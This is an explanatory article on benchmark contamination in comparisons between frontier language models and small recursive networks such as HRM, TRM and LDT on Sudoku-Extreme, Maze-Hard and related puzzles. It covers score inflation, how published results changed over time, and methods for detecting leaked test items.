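# Benchmark contamination in comparisons of frontier language models with small specialised models on puzzles and arithmetic

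## The models, the tests and what contamination means

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test problems, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. A benchmark score should predict how well a model will do on new problems, but if the model trained on the test problems, the score may reflect recall instead. Machine-learning researchers have known about this for decades, but large language models have made contamination much harder to detect. Developers train these models on a large part of the public web and mostly do not publish the data, so outsiders cannot search it for a given puzzle.

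Since 2025, contamination has also been a problem in comparisons between very small neural networks, each trained on one kind of puzzle, and general-purpose language models, some of them more than ten thousand times larger. The small network sometimes scores higher. Whichever model does better, the result's value as evidence about reasoning depends partly on what data each model was trained on.

### The two models

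A small specialised model is a network trained only on one task or a narrow family of tasks, often with fewer than 30 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 27 million parameters, usually called HRM. It started from random weights and learned each task from about 1,000 solved examples, with no English text. It receives a grid as a row of symbols and outputs the whole completed grid at once.

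*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reduced the design to a two-layer network of 5 to 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM holds a current guess at the answer and a block of scratch numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it uses the puzzle and the guess to revise the scratch numbers several times, then revises the guess. Training it on Sudoku generally took less than 36 hours on a single graphics processor. Later networks are similar in size. Those in *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) have 7 to 25 million parameters.

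The 1,000 examples are the training Sudokus before augmentation. Jolicoeur-Martineau shuffled each one in 1,000 ways that keep it valid, for instance by swapping digits throughout the grid, so the small model trained on about a million puzzles derived from only 1,000 independent ones. This recipe was still standard in October 2026, when *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) followed it.

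A frontier model is one of the strongest general-purpose language models at a given date, usually with undisclosed training data. It receives the same puzzle as text and writes its answer piece by piece, so one wrong digit can make the whole grid wrong. In a zero-shot test, it gets instructions but no worked examples in the prompt and no training for the test. Wang and colleagues obtained their language-model scores for Sudoku and mazes by sending the puzzles through the developers' APIs. Anyone with their dataset can list every puzzle that HRM trained on, but nobody outside the developers can do the same for most of the language models in the comparison.

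### The tasks

A Sudoku solver must complete a partly filled 9 × 9 grid so that each row, column and 3 × 3 block contains the digits 1 to 9 once each. The usual test set is Sudoku-Extreme, which Wang and colleagues compiled from public collections, including puzzles that hobbyists rate as exceptionally hard. It has 1,000 training puzzles and, by the count in *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025), 422,786 test puzzles. A good solver program has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle. A model gets credit only if every cell is right. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) notes that anyone can download the test puzzles from the open web.

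The maze task is to find the shortest route between two cells of a 30 × 30 grid. The common version, Maze-Hard, includes only mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110 steps. It has 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing.

The ARC puzzles (from "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus") differ in that each task has its own rule. The solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after a transformation, and gets two attempts to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. A language model reads the grids as rows of integers, each standing for a colour, in the file format described by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. The second edition has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, and its repository, *ARC AGI 2*, reserves the evaluation tasks for models "that have never seen these tasks before". The answers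 to the public tasks are public too, so a model meets that condition only if whoever assembles its training data leaves the evaluation tasks out.

In multi-digit arithmetic, the solver multiplies or adds two whole numbers and must get every digit right. The problems get harder as the numbers get longer. The test is useful because there are so many possible problems. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a web crawl could easily contain all their products. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. No training set contains more than a tiny fraction of the ten-digit problems.

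### Instance contamination and task contamination

Call one concrete problem, such as a particular grid or a particular product, an instance. Instance contamination means that a test instance, or a version equivalent to it, was in the training data. Task contamination means that the training data held many examples of the same task, though not the test instances themselves. Suppose that the test contains one particular Sudoku and the product 4,817 × 2,936 (which is 14,142,712):

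| In the training data | Sudoku | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same grid with its solution | "4,817 × 2,936 = 14,142,712" |
| Equivalent copy | The grid with all 3s and 7s exchanged | "2,936 × 4,817 = 14,142,712" |
| Reworded copy | The same clues as a list of sentences | A story about 4,817 crates of 2,936 screws each |
| Task contamination only | A million other Sudokus with solutions | Many other four-digit products with working |

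Published definitions make much the same distinctions. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) separates exact contamination, where the leaked data are copies of test items, from semantic contamination, where every test item has a counterpart with the same meaning in the training data. Both are instance contamination in the sense above. Its third category, domain-level contamination, covers training data from the same or approximately the same distribution as the test, such as another random slice of the benchmark. By that standard, every small specialised model in these comparisons is openly and deliberately contaminated. The 1,000 training Sudokus, for example, come from the same collection as the test Sudokus. But Wang and colleagues split the collection so that no test puzzle is a transformed version of a training puzzle, which rules out instance contamination for the small model.

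The boundary is less clear than it looks in the table. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. That works well for programming exercises, but in arithmetic one carefully worked long multiplication would count as a duplicate of every other, because it contains, in principle, the method for all of them. For puzzles and sums, it is more useful to count an item as a duplicate only if its solution gives the test answer once the relabelling or rewording is undone.

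Task contamination is also a matter of degree. Li and Flanigan, in *Task Contamination*, raised it as a threat to the label "zero-shot", since a model trained on thousands of solved examples is not really working from instructions alone. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, illustrate the range with school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three of them may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next more by repeating a familiar procedure than by reasoning.

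### When practice counts as skill

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) states that training on the test task is "not a malpractice", and for many purposes this is right. Someone who wants Sudokus solved should pick the system that solves the most, whether or not it has practised on a million others.

Contamination matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which design reasons better, or how a model will handle a kind of puzzle it wasn't trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. They tested 56 language models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones of equal training compute by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they gave every model the same additional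 training on task-relevant examples, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so most of the apparent progress had come from practice on the kinds of tasks being tested.

Unfamiliarity with a test's format also distorts scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a base model with versions that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then adapted every model to the test format by giving it one solved example, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded answers matching the model's own majority answer. The lead almost disappeared, though one family that had learned from a stronger teacher model kept an advantage. Direct testing had missed much of the mathematics that the base model could already do.

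Both effects influence comparisons between small and large models, but in opposite directions. A frontier model trained heavily on Sudoku may appear to be a general reasoner, while one trained on few Sudokus written as strings of 81 characters may score below its real ability when compared with a small model trained only on that format.

### What a contaminated score contains

Instance contamination is easier to put into numbers. Let c be the share of test items that the model saw in training, a its accuracy on the items it did not see, and m its accuracy on the items it did. The reported score is then

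S = (1 − c)a + cm

Suppose a frontier model's accuracy is a = 0.40 on unseen items and m = 0.95 on leaked ones, and 30% of the test has leaked, so c = 0.30. Its overall score is then S = 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.28 + 0.285 = 0.565. In a published table, it would rank above a small model that scores 0.50 with no leaked items, even though the small model is more accurate on new puzzles, at 0.50 compared with 0.40.

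Contamination raises a model's score by c(m − a), where c is the share of test items that leaked into its training data, m is its accuracy on those items and a is its accuracy on unseen items. In this example, the increase is 0.165. The ranking reverses once c exceeds about 0.18, so a partial leak is enough to reverse it.

The value of c is realistic, at least for popular text benchmarks. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large public training corpus and found 27.7% of MMLU in it and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge (a school science quiz unrelated to the ARC grids). Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test items of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data. The developers have since fixed the error. An m of 0.95 is a more generous assumption, since a model does not reliably reproduce everything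 it has seen. When Spiesberger and colleagues deliberately trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of a Python programming test, it scored 63.0% on that half and 48.8% on the other. Its score on the whole test was therefore 55.9%, inflated by about 7 points.

The formula attributes the gap between m and a to the model having seen the items, but leaked items may also be easier. Spiesberger and colleagues report that, on a competitive-programming benchmark, the easier problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data. A more serious problem is that leaked items can raise a as well. In the same group's experiment with MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, training on copies of half the items raised accuracy from 66.0% to 87.9% on the copied half and to 87.3% on the half the model had never seen. Comparing seen with unseen items would have shown a gap of only 0.6 points,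 although accuracy had risen by more than 21 points. Accuracy on a related detective-story test did not change, which suggests that the model had learned MuSR rather than how to solve mysteries in general, though its accuracy on that test was near chance to begin with. So even a correct value of a measures accuracy on new instances of a task the model may have practised heavily.

### Which results contamination undermines

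Usually m is larger than a, so contamination can only raise the frontier model's score. If the frontier model still loses, its accuracy on unseen items is even lower than its published score, and the small model's lead on those items is at least as large as the published one. For example, Wang and colleagues report that language models score zero on hard Sudokus, and leaked puzzles cannot explain that result. Other problems might, such as the prompt or a limit on the length of the answer.

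A win for the frontier model is harder to interpret, because its score S depends on three unknowns. An uncontaminated model with a = 0.565 would also score 0.565. An upper estimate of c is still enough to confirm some wins. Since m cannot exceed 1, a must be at least (S − c)/(1 − c). With c = 0.30, a frontier model that scores above 0.65 must score above 0.50 on the unseen items, even if it has memorised the rest perfectly. A score of 0.565 guarantees only 0.38 on the unseen items, so it doesn't show that the model is better than 0.50 on them. Contamination therefore casts doubt mainly on the large model's wins, especially the narrow ones.

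Contamination can also lower a score when the test contains an altered version of a famous problem. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made each of 97 well-known puzzles trivial with a minimal edit. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is an easy yes, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. Models that did well on the originals tended to fail the easy versions by reusing steps from the original solution. Every model did better when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the story, in this case to football fans who switch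 clubs, so the failures were not simply due to an inability to do the reasoning.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, linked the effect to memorisation more directly. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 30 popular riddles and 30 near-identical questions with the trick removed. The models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the plain questions, while people did better on the plain questions. The researchers also checked which riddles each model could continue word for word from the first 40% of the text. The more fully a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to answer it correctly and the less likely it was to answer the plain version correctly. The models ran without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided this failure, so the effect may not be as large in newer systems at their strongest settings.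 *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of failure in eleven models, using 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles.

On items like these, the remembered answer is wrong, so m falls below a and contamination lowers the score. If a frontier model loses to a small model on a set of altered classic puzzles, the loss is therefore suspect, because the frontier model might have solved puzzles with the same logic in an unfamiliar setting. This probably matters little for Sudoku grids or long multiplications, which rarely have a famous original.

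## Published comparisons on Sudoku and mazes

The small specialised model wins the best-known comparisons on Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard. Until October 2026, the frontier models in these comparisons solved none of the puzzles. A score of zero can reflect the test settings as well as a model's ability, for instance if the model ran with its reasoning mode off. The researchers published little about how they ran the tests, so the zeros are hard to interpret.

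### The first results

In a comparison that Wang and colleagues published in June 2025, HRM solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme and 74.5% of Maze-Hard after training on 1,000 puzzles of each kind. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini-high (a small OpenAI reasoning model at a high effort setting) scored 0% on both. An ordinary transformer of HRM's size, trained on the same examples, also scored 0% on both.

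The paper's abstract describes HRM's performance on complex Sudokus as "nearly perfect" and mentions only 1,000 training samples, but HRM failed on almost half of the test when trained on 1,000 puzzles. The near-perfect result comes from a separate experiment in which it trained on 3,831,994 puzzles.

HRM does better than an ordinary transformer because it works on its answer repeatedly. An ordinary transformer passes the puzzle through its layers once and must then output the whole solution. HRM has two parts, each with a block of numbers that serves as working memory. The fast part updates its memory several times while the slow part's memory stays fixed. Then the slow part updates once, using the fast part's result, and the fast part continues from there. After a set number of these cycles, HRM outputs a complete grid, which ends the round. The next round starts from the memory left by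 the previous one.

During training, the program compares the grid with the true solution and adjusts the network after every round. HRM therefore learns to improve half-finished answers, including its own wrong ones. Jolicoeur-Martineau calculates that 16 rounds give it the depth of a 384-layer network, although it has eight layers. When Wang and colleagues decoded the grids from intermediate steps, they saw something like trial and error on Sudoku, in which rule-breaking digits appeared and later changed. On mazes, HRM seemed to try several routes at once and then drop the blocked ones.

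*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how much the repetition matters by training several architectures on the same Sudokus and scoring them on 500 test puzzles. Two recurrent networks, which reuse their layers, solved 51.4% and 48.4% of the puzzles, while a plain transformer and an older non-repeating design solved almost none. The recurrent networks also filled in more cells correctly with each round.

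*Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) goes further and concludes that single-pass models cannot solve these puzzles whatever their capacity. That is too strong, since the plain transformer of Wang and colleagues reached 16.9% on Sudoku when it trained on the full 3.8 million puzzles. Repetition seems to make learning from 1,000 examples possible, but a model can solve some hard Sudokus without it.

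In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau raised the scores to 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme and 85.3% on Maze-Hard with TRM, which replaces HRM's two networks with one. Much of the gain on Sudoku came from a change in training. HRM learns from only the last step of each network, while TRM learns from a full cycle of revisions. When TRM was trained HRM's way, it scored only 56.5% on Sudoku-Extreme.

The two headline scores come from different versions of TRM. The version that solved 87.4% of the Sudokus has 5 million parameters and a layer that suits small grids of fixed size, and it solved none of the mazes. The version that solved 85.3% of the mazes uses attention, the standard transformer mechanism for relating distant parts of the input, and it solved 74.7% of the Sudokus. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) found that TRM's accuracy on unseen Sudokus declines late in training, so results also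 depend on when training stops.

### One set of language-model runs

Jolicoeur-Martineau lists the same three language models as the HRM paper by Wang and colleagues, again with scores of zero on both tests. According to an appendix, these scores come from the HRM paper. The two papers therefore report only one experiment on language models, although they provide independent evidence about small networks.

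That experiment is hard to assess because Wang and colleagues don't report the prompt, the number of puzzles or any limit on answer length. The number of puzzles matters because a score of zero on a small sample is weak evidence. If a model fails all of n puzzles, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 20 puzzles that is roughly 14% by exact calculation, and for 200 it is 1.5%. Wang and colleagues are also not quite consistent, since they report 0% in one place and write in another that the baselines "almost never" solve the tasks.

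Jolicoeur-Martineau labels the Claude model "Claude 3.7 8K", which presumably means it was limited to about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A newer Claude model later used an average of 50,794 tokens per puzzle on the same benchmark. If the older model needed a similar number, an 8,000-token limit would have made it fail most puzzles, however well it reasoned.

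Other publications then reused the zero scores. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* took its Sudoku-Extreme scores for language models from the earlier papers and presented them under a heading with the claim that the benchmark "resists parameter scaling". The settings used to test the language models are unknown, so the scores can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the settings. This applies even to the zero for DeepSeek R1, which looks like evidence for the claim because the model has 671 billion parameters.

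Pathway (2026), a company that develops alternatives to the transformer, reported in March that its BDH model had solved 97.4% of about 250,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. The figure comes from the company's internal data. In the announcement, Pathway doesn't explain which puzzles it used, although the usual test set has 422,786, and it gives no parameter count or training set. The 0% listed for "leading LLMs" comes from the HRM paper and refers to the same three models from 2025. In TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs*, Pathway's chief executive cited these three zeros as evidence of a structural limit in language models. By then the runs were almost a year old, and all three models had successors.

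### A company demonstration with its own runs

Logical Intelligence, another company with a rival architecture, did test newer language models. *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) describes a public web page where the company's model, Kona, and several frontier models tried to solve the same hard Sudokus. After about a week, Kona had solved 96.2%, in an average of 313 milliseconds. The language models had a combined success rate of 2%, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, had solved 6.9%.

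The costs differed even more. Logical Intelligence spent about $4 on computing for the nearly 13,000 puzzles that Kona solved and about $11,000 on the language models, mostly for Claude's tokens.

The demonstration is less useful as a measurement. Visitors could enter their own Sudoku or load a random hard one, so there was no fixed test set and nobody outside the company knows how hard the puzzles were. The language models ran for up to 90 seconds before giving a wrong answer or timing out. Logical Intelligence says that Kona did not train on solved puzzles, but the post doesn't describe its training data. Still, the 6.9% result shows that by early 2026 at least one frontier model could solve some hard Sudokus without running code, even under a short time limit.

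### The Lattice Deduction Transformer and the April test

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) describes LDT, a network of 800,000 parameters that is the smallest model discussed here and the most accurate small model so far. It was trained on 1,000 Sudokus in 13 minutes on one Nvidia B200 processor. It solved 99.988% of the full test set within 1,000 rounds of search and 99.999% within 10,000. A version with 1.8 million parameters solved 99.8% of Maze-Hard.

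LDT works more like a person with a pencil than HRM or TRM does. It keeps a list of the digits that are still possible for each empty cell. At each step, the network crosses out digits it predicts are impossible. When it can't cross out any more, the program picks an undecided cell at random and fills in the digit the network rates highest. If the network detects a contradiction, the program restarts from the original puzzle. It makes 64 attempts in parallel and returns the first complete grid that the network accepts.

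If no attempt succeeds within the limit, LDT gives no answer, so it rarely gives a wrong one. Across three trained copies and about 1.27 million puzzle attempts, it returned four wrong grids. LDT's 99.99% comes from a network combined with a search procedure, while HRM's 55.0% comes from a single run of the network per puzzle.

For the first version of the paper, Davis and colleagues ran their own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026, using 200 puzzles each from Sudoku-Extreme, Maze-Hard and a less familiar game called Snowflake Sudoku. In Snowflake Sudoku, the cells are triangles grouped into hexagons, and the player fills in the digits 1 to 6 so that no digit repeats within a hexagon or within certain groups that cross hexagons. The prompt lists all of these groups.

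The three models made 1,800 attempts and solved no puzzles. With 200 puzzles per test, chance cannot plausibly explain the zeros. At face value, the results confirmed the 2025 finding on newer models and extended it to a third kind of puzzle.

### The October test

Six months later, Davis and colleagues tested three newer models and got very different results. They sent 50 puzzles from each benchmark to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. They set the reasoning effort to "high" and allowed up to 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle. The table gives the share of puzzles solved, with the average output tokens and cost per puzzle in brackets.

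| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | Hard Snowflake Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% (50,794; $1.02) | 26% (14,319; $0.29) | 100% (3,797; $0.08) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% (28,336; $1.42) | 26% (11,906; $0.60) | 100% (2,303; $0.13) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% (18,797; $0.19) | 12% (11,457; $0.12) | 96% (2,447; $0.03) |

Fifty puzzles is a small sample, so the 95% intervals are wide: about 54% to 79% for GPT-6 Astra's Sudoku score and about 31% to 58% for GPT-6.1 Sol's. At $1.42 per puzzle, the full test of 422,786 Sudokus would cost about $600,000, which helps explain why nobody runs these models on all of it.

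Many of the failures on Sudoku came from token limits or provider errors rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 left 23 puzzles unsolved, and on 14 of them it reached the limit of 100,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra lost 6 puzzles to provider errors and GPT-6.1 Sol lost 11, in some cases after as long as 52 minutes. Davis and colleagues counted all of these as unsolved. Without them, the success rates would be 75% for Claude Opus 5.5 (27 of 36), 77% for GPT-6 Astra (34 of 44) and 56% for GPT-6.1 Sol (22 of 39). These figures are probably too generous, because a model is more likely to run out of tokens or time on a hard puzzle, but they show that the published scores partly measure the limits of the test.

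When the models returned a wrong Sudoku solution, it most often repeated a digit in a row, column or block. GPT-6.1 Sol made this error 12 times, GPT-6 Astra 4 times and Claude Opus 5.5 3 times. In a few other solutions, the models changed one of the given digits.

On mazes, each frontier model returned between 14 and 21 routes that reached the goal but were longer than necessary. Each also returned 16 to 18 malformed grids, almost always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. These malformed grids made up about a third of the frontier models' maze answers. HRM, TRM and LDT can't return a row of the wrong length because they fill in a grid of fixed size. LDT's maze errors were mostly overlong routes too, but it made far fewer of them, and they were usually only two steps too long.

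LDT still clearly outperforms the frontier models on Sudoku and mazes. Contamination would normally have helped the frontier models, so it doesn't undermine that result. On hard Snowflake Sudoku, LDT and the frontier models both solve every test puzzle, but LDT needed training on at least 1,000 solved examples of the game, whereas the frontier models worked from a written list of the rules.

### Why the scores rose

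Frontier models scored zero on Sudoku-Extreme in April and between 44% and 68% in October. Newer models may reason better. They may also have been trained on the test puzzles, or trained heavily on Sudoku in general. Or the April test may have understated what models could already do. These explanations could all be true, but the evidence for them differs a good deal.

Leaked test puzzles are unlikely to explain most of the rise. If GPT-6 Astra could solve only the Sudoku puzzles it had memorised, it would need to have memorised about 68% of the test set, or some 287,000 grids, to score 68%. If 30% of the puzzles had leaked and the model had memorised all of them, it would still have to solve (0.68 − 0.30)/0.70, or about 54%, of the rest to reach that score.

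The length of the answers is also evidence against recall, though weaker. A model that has memorised a solution needs to write only 81 digits, but it might write out long working for a puzzle it has partly memorised.

The Snowflake results are stronger evidence against memorisation. For the October test, Davis and colleagues used a new generator that gives every puzzle its own random layout, so the models very probably had not seen these puzzles. The models solved nearly all of them. If they relied mainly on memory, they should score higher on the public Sudokus than on new puzzles of an obscure kind, but they score much lower. The Snowflake puzzles are smaller and easier for these models, which explains the direction of the gap. Even so, near-perfect scores on new puzzles show that the models can work through constraints they read in a prompt.

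Practice on Sudoku is harder to rule out. A program can generate any number of Sudokus and check the answers, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model receives a reward for each correct solution. If developers added such training between the spring and autumn models, Sudoku scores would rise without any leak of test puzzles. Nobody outside the companies can check whether they did. Success on Snowflake Sudoku suggests a skill that extends beyond ordinary Sudoku, though practice on a broad mix of logic puzzles could also have produced that skill.

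An experiment by Davis and colleagues suggests what kind of practice would be needed. They fine-tuned seven copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model with about 1,000 times as many parameters as LDT. Each copy trained on 1,000 Sudokus with their solutions but no working, then attempted test puzzles of the same kind. For six copies, the researchers made the puzzles by blanking a fixed number of random cells in finished grids. The copy for grids with one blank was right 98.6% of the time, the copy for 16 blanks 55.9%, and the copy for 32 blanks 8.7%. The seventh copy trained on Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, which have about 56 blanks. At the end of training it solved none of 256 test puzzles, even with 32 tries at each.

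So a language model doesn't become good at hard Sudokus just by seeing a thousand of them with their answers. A frontier model is much larger and may have seen millions, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of exposure at that scale. But if practice explains the October scores, it probably included the intermediate steps, either written out in the training data or developed by the model during reinforcement learning.

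The remaining explanation is that the two tests were not comparable. The published prompts are the same for both, so the wording doesn't explain the difference. For the October test, Davis and colleagues report the reasoning effort, the token and time limits, the treatment of errors, the average answer length and the types of failure. For the April test, they report the models, the number of puzzles, the prompts and the scores, but not the reasoning effort, the limits or how the models failed. No model took part in both tests.

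The April zeros on Snowflake Sudoku are the best reason to suspect the protocol. The April puzzles came from an earlier generator that used one fixed layout for each size, and some had extra clues added back to make them easier. Three leading models failed all 200. For October, the researchers kept only puzzles that a simple solver can't finish without guessing. Three newer models solved 96% to 100% of this harder set, using only a few thousand tokens per puzzle. Real progress could be that fast over six months, but a model that reasons at all should solve at least a few easy puzzles, and GPT-5.2, which is older than GPT-5.4, had already solved some hard Sudokus in the Kona demonstration.

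A low token limit could have produced zeros on Sudoku-Extreme, where the October models needed an average of 19,000 to 51,000 tokens. It is less likely to explain the results on Snowflake Sudoku, where they needed fewer than 4,000, unless the limit was very low or the older models used far more tokens. A more likely cause is that reasoning was switched off. The prompts tell the model to respond only with the finished grid, which still lets a model with reasoning on work through the puzzle before answering. With reasoning off, the model has to write the solution immediately. The Qwen copy trained on real Sudoku-Extreme puzzles attempted something close to this and failed.

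Davis and colleagues call the April models "chain-of-thought LLMs", meaning models that write out intermediate steps, but the term describes what the models can do and doesn't establish which setting they ran at. A fault in the text version of the Snowflake puzzles could also have caused the zeros. LDT could have scored perfectly on the same set despite such a fault, because it received the puzzles as a grid and learned the layout from examples. All of this is inference, and the published details don't show that anything went wrong in April, but they are too sparse to show that the zeros reflect the models' reasoning ability.

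The two tests therefore don't establish a jump from 0% to 68% in six months. The October scores are well documented and show what those models could do under generous limits, but nobody knows what their predecessors would have scored under the same conditions. Some of the rise, perhaps most of it, is probably real progress in reasoning, though the April test isn't a reliable baseline for measuring that progress.

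The October models solved about half of the puzzles, which contradicts the argument that language models can't solve such puzzles in principle. Logical Intelligence wrote in February that neither more computing nor more Sudokus would help, because a language model commits to each token as it writes and can't easily revise earlier choices. This is true of the final grid, but in the working before it, a model can write down a guess, find a contradiction several lines later and cross the guess out. Searching this way is slow and takes many tokens, while a small network that searches directly needs a tiny fraction of the computation. The difficulty of revising earlier tokens is a good explanation for this inefficiency.

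Retesting the older models would settle much of the uncertainty about the rise. If Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 scored well above zero on the same 50 Sudokus with October's settings, that would show that the April protocol was at fault. In October, running 50 Sudokus cost about $10 to $71 per model.

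## Looking for test items in the training data

Researchers have several ways to check whether a frontier model trained on the test puzzles, either by searching its training data or by looking for signs that it remembers particular puzzles. Both would give more direct evidence than scores, which can't settle the question alone. Most of these methods work poorly when the leaked copy differs from the original, and outsiders can't run the stronger ones on closed models.

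### Where the Sudoku puzzles came from

Wang and colleagues compiled Sudoku-Extreme from collections that were already public. About 1.15 million easy puzzles came from a dataset on the data-science site Kaggle, a list of puzzles with only 17 clues, and random samples of all possible Sudokus. The 3.1 million hard puzzles came from the Magictour 1465 list and from lists that members of a Sudoku forum maintain.

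People who write Sudoku solvers use the same lists as benchmarks. In *Nerd Sniped*, the programmer t-dillon compares several solvers on them and describes the design of tdoku, the program that Wang and colleagues used to rate difficulty. t-dillon reports that the 17-clue list has about 49,000 puzzles and the forum's list more than 2 million.

The solutions are online too, which matters because clues alone are only part of a leak. The dataset page of Sapient AI, the company behind HRM, lists a public Sudoku-Extreme file with 4.25 million rows, enough for the training and test puzzles together. The file last changed on 17 October 2024. The account that updates it has also posted related collections. One, on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, has the clues, full solution and difficulty rating in each row. Another, imone's *sudoku-hard-v2*, had a public test file by November 2024. The frontier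 models that Davis and colleagues tested in October 2026 could therefore have trained on the answers.

Other people have since reposted some of the puzzles in new forms. l6cao's *llm_sudoku_eval_trace* contains logs from language-model tests, including Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with their answers. Another dataset on Hugging Face presents puzzles from the forum list as text exercises, with the rules and the solution. A developer who left the official test file out of the training data could still have included these copies.

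Sudoku-Extreme carefully separates its training and test puzzles, but this protects against contamination only for the small model. A language model could still have seen the test puzzles during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, because a web crawl could include both sets as well as the older lists.

Hard puzzles may also be better represented online than ordinary ones. Abakcus' *The world's hardest Sudoku* describes a 23-clue puzzle that the Finnish mathematician Arto Inkala spent three months designing and newspapers reprinted. Few puzzles are that famous, but enthusiasts rate and repost hard ones, while a randomly generated puzzle may exist in only one file. Hard Sudokus may therefore leak more often than easy ones, unlike the programming problems that Spiesberger and colleagues studied. If so, leaks would raise scores most on the hardest puzzles, where a high score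 looks most like good reasoning.

### A trillion versions of one grid

A search for exact copies would miss most of the possible equivalents of a Sudoku. Anyone can turn a valid Sudoku into another by relabelling the digits, which allows 9! = 362,880 versions. The three rows within a horizontal band of blocks can go in any of 6 orders, and so can the three bands themselves, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 arrangements of the rows. The columns allow another 1,296. Reflecting the grid along its diagonal doubles the total:

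9! × 6⁸ × 2 = 1,218,998,108,160

One grid therefore has about 1.2 trillion versions, though a few symmetrical grids have fewer. A square maze has at most 16 (eight rotations and reflections, doubled by swapping the start and the goal), and a product of two numbers has two.

A text search of the training data can miss a Sudoku that has been altered. Replacing every digit with the next one up, and 9 with 1, changes every clue. Only the pattern of blanks stays the same, and moving a few rows and columns changes that too. A search can also miss an exact copy, because people write Sudokus in different ways. Norvig's *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle Quickly* shows the same puzzle in four common text formats. Some use dots for blanks and others use zeros, and some add spaces or lines between the blocks.

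Anyone who has the training data can search it for transformed copies of test Sudokus. A program can find every Sudoku in the data, convert each one to a standard version (for instance, the equivalent that comes first in numerical order) and compare the results with the standard versions of the test puzzles. This catches every transformed copy, but for a closed model, only the developers could do it.

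A transformed copy is probably less useful to a language model than an exact one, because to recall the answer the model would have to identify two very different-looking grids as equivalent and then undo the changes. In the earlier formula, m (the accuracy on leaked items) may be close to a (the accuracy on unseen ones) when the copy is heavily transformed. Exact copies in a familiar format are the greater concern, and they are also the easiest to detect.

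### Four ways to look for a leak

| Test | What it requires | Sign of contamination | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | The data contain long runs of words from the test | Misses reworded or transformed copies |
| Completing a truncated question | Ability to prompt the model | The model writes the missing part word for word | Misses items the model learned from but can't recite |
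| Likelihood | The probability the model assigns to each token | The original wording is more probable than close variants | Misses most reworded copies |
| Removing the reasoning | Control over how the answer begins | Immediate answers are right more often on the original than on altered versions | Needs altered versions of equal difficulty |

### Searching for overlapping text

In the simplest check, a program searches the training data for short runs of consecutive words from each test question. The tester can then compare the model's score on the whole test with its score on the questions that had no match.

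*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes OpenAI's search for test items in GPT-3's training data. For a quarter of the benchmarks, the search flagged more than half of the questions as possible leaks, but removing them usually made almost no difference to the score. Even with full access to the training data, the researchers couldn't tell whether their search had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect. They reported no results for several language-modelling tests because they could not extract a reliably clean part.

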